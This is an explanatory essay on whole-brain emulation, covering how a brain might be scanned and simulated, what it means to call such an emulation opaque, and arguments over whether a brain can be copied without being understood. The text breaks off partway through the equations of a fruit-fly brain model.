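# Whole-brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence, and how its opacity might decline

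## What whole-brain emulation is, and what it means to call one opaque

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to build a machine intelligence by copying a brain. Engineers would scan a brain in very fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model of its parts, and run the model. A good enough copy would behave much as the original did. Nobody has done this with a human brain or, by the field's stricter standards, with any animal's. Unlike other plans for intelligent machines, this one would require its builders to know a great deal about brain cells but possibly very little about how those cells produce a mind. They could therefore build a machine that thinks without being able to explain how it does so.

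### Copying a brain in three steps

Brains work largely through nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron receives signals on branching threads called dendrites. When enough signals arrive together, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down another thread called the axon. The axon passes the signal to other neurons at junctions called synapses, usually by releasing a chemical. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to spike and others less, and many grow stronger or weaker with use, which is a large part of how animals learn. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a researcher in the field. A connectome, or wiring diagram, maps which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Neuroscientists also use the word for coarser maps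 that show only the links between brain regions, but people who want to copy brains mean the neuron-level kind.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of emulation into three steps. In the first, researchers record neurons in a living animal, either with implanted electrodes or with microscopes that detect the glow of fluorescent indicators as cells become active. They may also switch chosen neurons on or off to see the effect. Modellers use these recordings to set quantities that a wiring diagram does not show, such as how readily a given neuron fires, and later to check the finished model against the real brain.

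The second step destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the sections, typically with an electron microscope. To produce the connectome, software then traces each neuron from one section to the next and people correct its mistakes, which is slow and expensive.

In the third step, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, connect them according to the connectome, and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They also have to give the model a simulated or robotic body and surroundings, so that it receives sensory input and its commands produce movement. Without a body, the model can produce activity but no behaviour to compare with the animal's.

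Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the roadmap that gave the field its vocabulary, listed only scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. It did not include recording a living brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues put first because, in their view, connectivity alone does not reveal firing rates, timing or the properties of synapses.

### Emulation and simulation

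The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by imitating the other machine's low-level workings. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes and effects that produce those results.

They also give a stricter version in symbols. Let the original system have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, given an input I, and produces an output O through a function g:

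x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X(t), its own rule F and its own output function G. It simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A match in outputs does not count if it comes entirely from the choice of G.

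Brains probably fail to meet this strict definition, as Sandberg and Bostrom admit. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference between two systems grows until they diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original brain might well have done, though not necessarily what it would have done at that moment.

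The definition also depends on what level of detail one chooses to reproduce. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the contents of memory and the operations of the processor, but not the currents in the circuits. Whether a brain has a comparable level, below which the details stop mattering, is itself a large question.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a diary. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, may convincingly imitate a woman's style and opinions if it is trained on everything she wrote in her diary. If asked about a childhood memory not recorded there, it will most likely generate a plausible answer. A true emulation of her brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. The language model can't do this because the diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of her brain.

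A much fuller record would not obviously make the method work. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a recording of a whole lifetime's experiences and actions, which they estimate at under 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. They compare this with at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, distributed over a grid of 10²² possible connections. If nobody could guess anything about the wiring in advance, specifying the location of each synapse would take about 28 bits, so the locations alone would take up more than ten times as many bits as the recording.

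The same test applies to more serious projects than the diary. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists intend to collect over five years. The model would count as an emulation only if it came to work internally as the brain does. Training rewards a model for matching its data, and a good match does not guarantee that the model works the same way as the brain.

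People use the term "whole-brain emulation" loosely. The company Eon Systems joined a model of the fruit fly's brain to a simulated body and called the result a whole-brain emulation, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Asimov Press' essay uses a stricter definition, which requires the wiring, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. According to the essay, no existing model has all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the original's neurons, and they set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation. A model that meets them may still be a poor copy. Its fidelity is a separate measure of how closely its activity and behaviour match the original's, including in situations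 that nobody used to build it.

A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation of one. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, the full human number, but Asimov Press notes that they had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

Sandberg and Bostrom's main targets for emulation are behavioural. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation would also keep most of the memories and skills of the original brain. They list the questions of whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original, but set them aside.

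### A separate route to machine intelligence

The idea of whole-brain emulation is much older than the tools for attempting it. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it back at least to 1929, when the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) gave the first popular account with technical detail, describing software that takes over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron. A year later Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful analysis of what emulation would require, and predicted that a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". By 2025 the largest piece of human brain that anyone had imaged and reconstructed at synaptic resolution was about a cubic millimetre.

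In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) argued for emulation as a rival to artificial intelligence. He considered what might happen if designing an intelligent system from scratch turned out to be one of the hardest design problems people ever face. Computers might then match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn to model small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, well enough to predict how each one's state changes, without knowing how the brain as a whole is organised. Someone could then take a brain apart, identify every unit and connection, and simulate the whole on a computer. Hanson called the result an upload, and stressed that its makers would need little understanding of anything above the lowest levels.

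Conventional AI needs a design for intelligence, or at least a training method that produces one, whereas emulation needs scanners, computers and good models of cells. Emulation also differs from brain-like or "neuromorphic" AI, which uses principles from the brain without copying any particular brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom, whose roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, added a second reason to treat emulation separately. They argued that emulation had a well-defined goal that researchers could apparently reach by extending existing technology, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success. This reason has held up less well than the first, because AI researchers now have many benchmarks, while emulation lacks agreed criteria for judging progress, as Zanichelli and colleagues themselves complain.

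### Opaque to whom, and when

An upload of the kind Hanson describes would be a working mind that its makers could not explain. Such a mind could be called "opaque", although philosophers have given that word a technical meaning that does not quite fit.

That meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to an observer X at a given moment if X does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". This opacity is relative to the observer, and it can end because X may learn. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. This stronger kind of opacity cannot end. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the machine performs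 its steps too fast, and in too complex a pattern, for any person or group to follow. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to language models, pointing out that neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind an output in real time.

An emulation meets the stronger definition too easily. Nobody could ever check all the arithmetic needed to run billions of model neurons, so the emulation would always be essentially opaque, whatever neuroscientists learned from it. A climate model is essentially opaque for the same reason, but climate scientists can often say a good deal about why their models produce the results they do.

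The definition can also go wrong in the opposite direction, as an example Humphreys takes from the physicist Steven Weinberg shows. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, its owner would have a mountain of computer tape and no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. The owner would have a record of every element and still not understand the water. Humphreys could answer that turbulence is itself one of the "epistemically relevant" elements, since he allows relevance to vary with the kind of process, but the definition would then depend on what "relevant" means.

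Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, turns this into a dilemma. If the elements of a simulation are large chunks, such as the solution of its equations at each moment, they plainly matter, but a scientist can know them, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that they all matter. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

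It makes sense to draw on both definitions for emulation. Beisbart's includes understanding and allows for degrees. Humphreys's is relative to an observer and a time, which lets us ask whether an emulation's builders could come to understand it better over the years. A working emulation is opaque to a given observer at a given time to the extent that the observer does not understand how the whole of it does what it does. It remains open whether brains are essentially opaque to people in this sense, so that no amount of study would help. Humphreys's argument from the speed and complexity of the computation does not settle the question.

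### Knowing the parts, the organisation and the behaviour

An observer might know three things about a brain or its copy. The first is the parts, meaning what the components are and the local update rule that determines each one's next state from its present state and inputs. A complete connectome also counts as knowledge of the parts, because it only lists which components connect to which. The second is the organisation of the whole, meaning what the parts do together and why that amounts to recognising a face or following an argument. The third is what behaviour to expect in a given situation.

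Someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without another. Sandberg and Bostrom think people could fully know how a piece of cortex is arranged and responds to signals without knowing why it is arranged that way. People also predict their old friends' behaviour without knowing anything about neurons. Crooked Timber (2026) observes that people can't access many of their own brain processes, although they can track what goes into them and what comes out.

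Hanson compared making an upload to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new language or machine. He wrote that one can port a program without understanding it if one understands the language it was written in. Imagine a company whose payroll program is thirty years old and whose original programmers have all retired. A new programmer translates it line by line, knowing exactly what each instruction does. The clerks know what payslip to expect for a given number of hours at a given rate, and they would notice a wrong one. The new version runs even if nobody at the company can say why the program holds back a small sum every March, or how its tax routines fit together. This lack of understanding becomes a problem when somebody wants to change the program, or when a case arrives that is unlike anything the clerks have seen.

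A program is opaque when we don't know how its parts work together, even if we understand every instruction perfectly and have a good record of predicting what it does.

Unlike the payroll programmer, who has a manual for the old language, neuroscientists have no manual for the brain, and they still disagree about what one would have to include. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, neuromodulatory peptides and the rules by which synapses change among the things that could be necessary. Hanson's uploaders can do without an account of the whole brain only if they have an adequate account of its parts, which nobody has yet.

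## The argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

Hanson thought that uploading a brain would require good models of its cells but no theory of its mind. Sandberg and Bostrom broke this idea into assumptions that scientists could, at least in principle, check separately. Some are much more likely to be true than others.

### What the argument assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom's most basic assumption is that brain activity is computable, or at least that any uncomputable part has no effect on behaviour. A process is computable if a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can work through it step by step. They add that computability would not by itself make emulation practical, since a computation that is possible in principle can still take far too long.

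Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, doubts that digital computers are suited to emulating a brain, because they work with discrete values, whereas many quantities in the brain, such as the interval between two spikes, vary continuously. The usual reply is that the brain's signals fluctuate at random, so once a computer's rounding errors are smaller than those fluctuations, the computer lacks no precision that the brain could have used. Shores answers that the noise is itself useful, because it helps neurons explore new settings as they learn, and that it may include rare, extreme jumps that are hard to imitate. This is a better reason to measure the noise carefully than to give up on digital machines, which can also generate random numbers with extreme jumps. As Shores says, an emulation with its own noise would diverge from the original person, but two runs of the same year in the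 original brain would also diverge from each other.

Sandberg and Bostrom's next assumption, which they call "non-organicism", is Hanson's point that the builders have to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the whole. Suppose the brain combines the features of an object into a single concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce it, even if the builders have never heard of this theory. Shores illustrates the principle with a swarm of gnats, which moves smoothly although each gnat seems to fly at random. Someone who learned how one gnat responds to the others could simulate thousands of them and reproduce the swarm's motion without a theory of swarms.

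A copyist also has to decide how much detail is enough. To avoid modelling every atom in a brain, Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation, meaning that at some level the larger-scale behaviour stops depending on the smaller-scale details. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays from large-scale quantities, without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, and predicting them accurately requires simulating the small scales too. In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple rule for the synapse's effect on signals could replace its detailed chemistry, or at a smaller scale, where average concentrations could replace individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences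 in behaviour. They accept that if no suitable level exists, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

The remaining computational assumptions concern tractability. Scientists must be able to understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately, and a computer that somebody could actually build must be able to run the result. (There is also an assumption about biology, which is that builders can leave out most of the body.)

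Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, doubts that the computation is tractable. He argues that people can know every component of a natural system, and every rule the components follow, and still have no efficient way to compute what the system will do. His example was protein folding, which he expected to remain beyond computers for a lifetime. The example is weaker now that trained networks such as AlphaFold predict the shapes of many proteins accurately. It was also a poor match for emulation. Lee relied on the belief that finding a protein's final shape is "NP-hard", meaning that its hardest cases would probably be impractical for any computer. An emulation updates each part from its present state and doesn't have to search for a best answer, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts, connections and time steps. The total may still be enormous if the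 model is very detailed.

If the other assumptions hold, non-organicism follows almost as a matter of logic. A modeller who has every part, connection and update rule at a level where nothing smaller matters has everything that determines what the whole will do. Shores reports an objection based on the work of Todd Feinberg, who thinks the brain's layers are so interconnected that none stands above the others. If so, Shores suggests, programmers would have to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones. This doesn't seem to follow. In a simulation, too, each part's next state can depend on thousands of others, and the computer looks up their present states and applies the rule. The programmers would need a theory of the higher levels only if they could not discover the lower-level rules without one. The more serious critics of the argument concentrate on whether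 they could, which is a practical question about how neuroscience makes progress.

### Eleven levels of detail

How much someone must understand to copy a brain depends on the copy's level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the model represents |
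|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in general terms, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions as modules, and the links between them |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual spikes, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents, voltages and the cell's state of modulation |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism in each compartment of a cell |
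| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are |
| 8 | How proteins have joined into complexes |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

A modeller near the top of the table needs relatively little computing power but has to know what each area of the brain computes, which emulation is supposed to make unnecessary. A modeller near the bottom can take most of the rules from basic physics but needs vast computing power, perhaps an impossible amount at level 11. Low-level models also need huge quantities of simple facts, such as the type and position of each molecule, while high-level models need a small number of very complicated facts about the contents of thought.

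A team can make up for some ignorance by modelling more detail. If it doesn't know whether a certain molecule matters, it can include the molecule, though this requires more scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, whose builders will have learned what they can leave out.

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would require levels 4 to 6 and a scan with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, while two others thought that some elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that capturing what makes one brain different from another would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute to the brain's computing would probably take level 6 or finer.

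This was a small group of people who had come to Oxford to discuss how to emulate brains, so their agreement is weak evidence. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on wiring diagrams, says the field has no consensus on what would be "good enough". He says some researchers think recordings of activity are enough, while others insist on accurate biophysics.

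Sandberg and Bostrom claim less than the term "non-organicism" suggests. Under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding", they concede that nobody could emulate a brain without some understanding of function. Modellers need theories to judge which data are relevant, and some knowledge of higher-level phenomena to test their models. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the builders of an emulation to learn a lot about low-level processes but remain far from fully understanding what those processes add up to.

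### A circuit that anyone could copy

A very small circuit shows how someone can copy a thing without understanding it. It has two inputs, A and B, which are each either 0 or 1. Two units in the middle, H1 and H2, receive both inputs. H1 fires if A + B is at least 1, and H2 fires if A + B is at least 2. An output unit fires if H1 − 2 × H2 is at least 1, where H1 and H2 count as 1 when they fire and 0 when they don't. The circuit can be in only four situations:

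| A | B | H1 | H2 | H1 − 2 × H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Copying this circuit takes nine numbers: three firing thresholds and the strengths of six connections. It also takes one update rule, which tells each unit to add up its weighted inputs and fire if the total reaches its threshold. A clerk with the numbers and the rule could run the circuit correctly for years without noticing that it detects when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The clerk would have perfect parts-level understanding but no whole-system understanding.

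In this example, the clerk could easily work out what the circuit does by reading down the last column. But the number of situations doubles with each added input. A circuit with forty inputs has more than a trillion, too many for the clerk to find the pattern just by listing cases. A longer list of thresholds and connection strengths wouldn't necessarily help explain the circuit either.

The example supports non-organicism, but the clerk starts with nine correct numbers and a correct rule, and neuroscientists have no equivalent.

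### Software on a new machine

Hanson originally compared emulating a brain to porting a program from one language to another. He gave a better version in an interview with the science journalist Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. To use an old program on a new computer, you could watch the program run, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or you could write an emulator of the old computer and run the program on that, without understanding the program. Hanson thinks people could emulate a brain in the same way if they had good enough scans and computers, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals.

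Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, had already objected to calling this "porting", because programmers can port only software that they understand in some detail. If anything, this correction helps Hanson, since writing an emulator requires less knowledge of the program. Lee's main objection is more damaging because it concerns emulation itself. He argues that one computer can emulate another because people designed both. Engineers prefer systems that are easy to reason about, but natural selection doesn't favor brains for being easy to understand.

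An essay in The New Atlantis explains that engineers build computers in layers, each of which needs some layer beneath it but could work equally well on a different one. For example, a program depends on the processor's instructions but not on what the processor is made of. The analogy between brains and computers illustrates scale separation, but it assumes that brains also have a layer of this kind and provides no evidence that they do.

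Hanson answered, in a passage Lee quotes, that brains process signals, and that the signals in any signal processor involve only a tiny fraction of its physical detail. As proof, he cited the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which do most of what a natural ear does and were made without simulating an ear in all its physical complexity. Lee replied that engineers did not scan and copy an ear, either. They had known for a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they knew what an ear was for and could build a different device to do the same job, whereas nobody has that sort of specification for the brain.

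Lee seems right about ears, because people understand the function of the organ they are replacing. But Hanson's general point has some merit. A brain keeps working while its molecules are replaced over the years, so its behaviour can't depend on every one of them. This doesn't show which details average out, or whether the details divide neatly into those that carry signals and those that only keep the cell alive.

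### Eight awkward facts about brain cells

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who tries to work out the brain's algorithms, has collected eight examples that make him pessimistic about copying a brain without understanding it. He agrees that the first step is to map a human connectome. He would also like the argument to be right, because he thinks an emulation that nobody could interpret or modify would be safer than one that people understood. But he expects that anyone who emulates a brain will first have to reverse-engineer it, working out what its various mechanisms are for.

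His first example is the release of milk during suckling. Every few minutes, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe, but Gareth Leng's research group and others took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the individual neurons, even though these neurons are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew all along what behaviour they were trying to get. The computer model that finally succeeded appeared in 2008. In it, dendrites release chemicals as well as receiving signals, and some of those chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a synapse.

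Other parts of the brain contain equally odd connections. In the thalamus, for instance, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal out through a dendrite. Modellers who assumed that dendrites only receive signals would get such a circuit wrong.

Several of the examples involve time. An animal that eats something and becomes nauseous a few hours later will learn to avoid the taste, but it won't learn this if the nausea comes within minutes or after a few days. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum reported a mechanism that may explain the delay. A new taste sets off two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin within 15 to 30 minutes. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. If a laboratory tested such a neuron for a few seconds at a time, assuming that only the last few seconds matter, the neuron would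 sometimes respond differently to the same input, and the experimenters would not know why.

Brain cells have other ways to store information. Neurons can do it by changing which of their genes are active, and glial cells change their gene activity over hours. Many receptors are metabotropic, meaning they set off a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Depending on the cell, these reactions may alter how its synapses change during learning, which genes it uses or which chemicals it makes, and the effect may last for almost any length of time. Byrnes accepts the conventional view that people learn mainly through changes at synapses, but he doesn't think the other changes are small enough to ignore. If he is right about gene activity, the workshop's preferred range of levels was too coarse, since genes are first included at level 7.

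The other two examples are failures. In one, researchers have not managed to reproduce all the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The other comes from a passage in the book *The Idea of the Brain* about simulating two particular circuits. Byrnes says he hasn't checked that passage.

Byrnes therefore suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of parts as it has functions, in which case copying it without understanding it would save little work. He thinks the case for copying is attractive partly because people imagine a few kinds of parts arranged into a great many kinds of machinery, which would make the parts easier to study than the machinery. He puts the number of functions at no more than the low thousands, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and those genes also have to specify the rest of the body.

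A comment under the forum post *Straightforward Steps to Marginally Improve Odds of Whole Brain Emulation* cites evidence on the number of parts. Researchers sequenced RNA from about four million neurons across the mouse brain and found cell types numbering in the low thousands. This fits Byrnes's suspicion, but as the comment suggests, it also gives the other side some encouragement, because laboratories could work through a list that long. Grouping neurons by RNA may, however, put together cells that behave differently or separate cells that behave alike.

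Byrnes picked the eight examples because they cause trouble, so they are not a random sample of brain mechanisms. None of them involves a part that is impossible to model, and the work on oxytocin neurons succeeded. Supporters of copying could therefore start with a simple electrical model of the brain and correct it wherever it failed to match experiments. Byrnes answers that the failures would be systematic, because the simple model would lack entire processes, and that the slow processes would be the hardest to learn from data. A recording of fixed length contains about 3,600 times fewer examples of a process that takes an hour than of one that takes a second, and about 86,400 times fewer of one that takes a day. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on short recordings, but a weaker one to a plan that identifies the slow chemistry directly in tissue.

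In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan by the researcher davidad, one participant says that the main obstacle would be "barcoding" the proteins in cell membranes, which means tagging them so that a scan can show where each kind is. These proteins include metabotropic receptors. Modellers could use a map of the receptors to see where the chains of reactions begin, but they would still have to find out what each chain does.

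### Finding mistakes without knowing what is right

Leng's group could tell when its model was wrong, because the model did not produce pulses. People who copy a circuit without knowing what it does have no such signal. Suppose a scan of the three-unit circuit wrongly records the effect of H2 on the output as +2 instead of −2. The output now fires when both inputs are on. Someone who knows that the circuit should detect "exactly one of two" will spot the error at once, but someone who knows only the parts will see a working detector of "at least one". Recording −1 instead of −2 would do no harm, because all four outputs would stay the same. Without knowing the function, the copyist can't tell which errors are worth fixing.

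Randal Koene came to a similar view by thinking about how an emulation project would go. *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes him as a neuroscientist and the founder of Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to emulation. On the podcast *Brain Inspired* he said that he used to stress how little one would need to know about the brain if one understood its underlying mechanisms. He now calls this "a bit naïve". It assumes that researchers have collected the right data, converted them correctly into the model's parameter values, and chosen the right model, all of which they have to test. To test a model of a human hippocampus, a region involved in memory, they need to know how human hippocampi work so that they can tell whether the model behaves like one. Only then can they ask whether it is a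 good copy of a particular person's hippocampus.

Koene still accepts part of the original idea, that researchers can copy what is special about Steve from the scan without understanding it, though they must learn a great deal about human brains in general. On this view, the builders of an emulation would know roughly how people form memories but not how Steve's brain stores the memory of his first day at school.

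Researchers can test a copy against recordings, which is the best reply to both Byrnes and Koene. If someone had recorded the three-unit circuit with both inputs on, comparing the copy with the recording would immediately reveal the wrong sign, even to someone who didn't know the circuit's purpose. This is one reason to record a living brain before scanning it, as Zanichelli and colleagues propose.

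But recordings can only partly test an emulation. They cover the situations that arose during recording, and a brain can meet vastly more. It also isn't obvious what counts as a match. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, even a good emulation will soon stop firing in step with the original. Testers will have to decide which differences are harmless, which requires some idea of what the activity is for. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, describes a related limit in the McGovern Institute's article. Researchers have had promising results inferring what individual neurons do by combining a connectome with training and existing knowledge of a circuit. The challenge, she says, is to do this for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

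Understanding and copying could also advance together. Asimov Press' essay treats emulations as scientific instruments for discovering how nature solves computational problems, so the explanation comes after the model. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly recommend a cycle in which researchers use limited emulations to decide what to measure next. A project would then meet Koene's requirement along the way. But in each round researchers must understand enough to judge the last model, so a team is unlikely to reach a tested human emulation while knowing nothing about how the brain works as a whole.

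### Whether the wiring is enough

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum raises a different objection to the argument. In *Everything and More* (2022), he asks whether a connectome would be enough to reproduce a person's psychology. If it were, two brains with the same wiring should have the same psychology, whatever chemicals are in them. This seems false, because serotonin, dopamine and many other substances change how neurons behave and can switch an entire circuit on or off. In *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to such changes. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering any connections. Testosterone also affects behaviour, and a wiring diagram doesn't include it.

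Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. Either the mind depends on functional details below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it, or consciousness depends on the brain's biology itself, so that no computer program could have it. He thinks both are bad for emulation. Emulation appealed to people because it seemed to spare them the need to know everything about the brain, but the further down the important details lie, the more they will have to know. If the brain's biology makes feelings possible, he adds, uploads might lack feelings and therefore motivation, which would make them "giant calculators that we neither knew how to control nor understood the mechanics of".

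This is a convincing argument against relying on the connectome alone. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, draws the same lesson from the worm, since scientists have long known its wiring but have not managed to emulate its brain activity. He wants to add each connection's chemical signature, along with images of activity throughout the animal as it behaves. But Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed using the wiring alone. Their level 5 includes a cell's state of modulation, level 6 includes neurotransmitter concentrations, and the workshop's consensus covered both levels.

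The claim that lower levels require people to "know more" is ambiguous. Lower levels require more data and computing, but not obviously a better explanation of the mind, and according to Sandberg and Bostrom a worse one is enough. A model that tracked every dopamine molecule would need a huge amount of data and computing, yet its builders might understand it less well than they would a coarser model. The facts that Mandelbaum cites therefore threaten the assumptions about tractability much more than they threaten non-organicism.

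The worry about motivation also has an answer. Mandelbaum grants, for the sake of argument, that mental events are physical events. If so, a sufficiently detailed emulation would have counterparts of the physical causes that get a person out of bed in the morning, and it would behave as a motivated person does. This leaves open whether it would feel anything. Mandelbaum might object that such behaviour isn't real motivation, but the machine would still do its work.

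### Training a copy on recordings

There is a way to avoid the difficulty of modelling the parts, which is not to model them. Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, proposes to train neural networks on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour until the networks can predict both. The builders first choose how finely to divide the brain, and record the activity w of each piece together with the stimuli s that the animal receives. They then train two functions:

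w(t) = R(w(t−1), s(t−1)),  behaviour(t) = E(w(t))

R predicts the next state of the recorded pieces, and E turns that state into behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation requires the brain's own update rule, whereas R is whatever rule the training produces. Mitelut expects the predictions to improve as the recordings become longer and finer. He conjectures that a good enough model would reproduce the animal's behaviour and even its conscious states, although nobody could explain how the brain produces them.

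Mitelut's evidence comes partly from surgery. When surgeons stimulate the brains of awake patients with electricity, the patients may experience emotions, see images or feel an urge to act. Brain states can therefore be produced artificially, and Mitelut infers that the natural way of producing them isn't essential. But after the surgeon applies the current, the patient's own neurons do everything else, so the experiments don't show that a system without those neurons could do the same.

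The proposal requires much less neuroscience than copying the parts. The builders don't have to classify cell types, work out update rules or decide which molecules matter. If taste aversion depends on something that happened five hours ago, a network with a long enough memory might learn the link without anybody knowing the chemistry. The builders do need a lot of data, and Mitelut thinks they could get enough. Recording from 128 pieces of brain in each of fifteen rodents, a thousand times a second for two years, would provide on the order of 100 trillion data points, which he compares with the estimated amount of text used to train GPT-4. The comparison overstates how much information the recordings would contain, because measurements taken a thousandth of a second apart in the same place are often nearly the same. A mouse also has 70 million neurons, so 128 pieces would give one signal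 for about every half a million neurons.

Such a model could make the right predictions through the wrong mechanism. A network trained on the inputs and outputs of the three-unit circuit might end up with one middle unit that fires if A − B is at least 1, another that fires if B − A is at least 1, and an output that fires if either of them does. All four outputs would be correct, but neither middle unit would do what H1 or H2 does. Recordings from H1 and H2 would reveal the difference, but much in a brain will always go unrecorded. Real neural circuits can also produce the same activity with different settings. A model of this kind is therefore only a simulation until its builders show otherwise.

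A network trained on brain recordings may be more opaque than a copy made from a scan. Each unit in a scanned copy stands for a particular neuron, so a researcher can look up its cell type, its connections and what biologists know about similar cells. The numbers inside a trained network have no such labels. Its builders would know how they trained it and how well it predicted recordings held back from training, but they would lack even the understanding of individual parts that the original argument led them to expect.

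A modular design might restore some of the labels. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests using many small networks, each trained to stand in for one piece of the brain and connected mainly to its neighbours, though he admits that the details involve a lot of handwaving. Researchers would then at least know which network corresponded to which piece. They could experiment on any trained model as freely as on other software, but they would need separate evidence that the brain worked the same way as the model.

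## What models built from wiring diagrams have reproduced

The fruit fly offers the best available test of whether copying a brain's parts is enough to reproduce what the brain does. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses, and several groups have built running models from maps of this kind. Each model combines copied wiring with assumptions about everything the map leaves out, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's success comes from the wiring.

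### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a very simple model of the whole fruit fly brain. It includes the 127,400 neurons whose reconstructions people had already checked, and uses the same standard "leaky integrate-and-fire" equations for all of them. Each model neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Spikes from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and can't respond again for 2.2 milliseconds.

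In the equations, v is a neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the input still acting on it, and time is in milliseconds:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20,  dg/dt = −g / 5

When neuron j fires, it changes the g of each neuron i that it connects to by an amount w:

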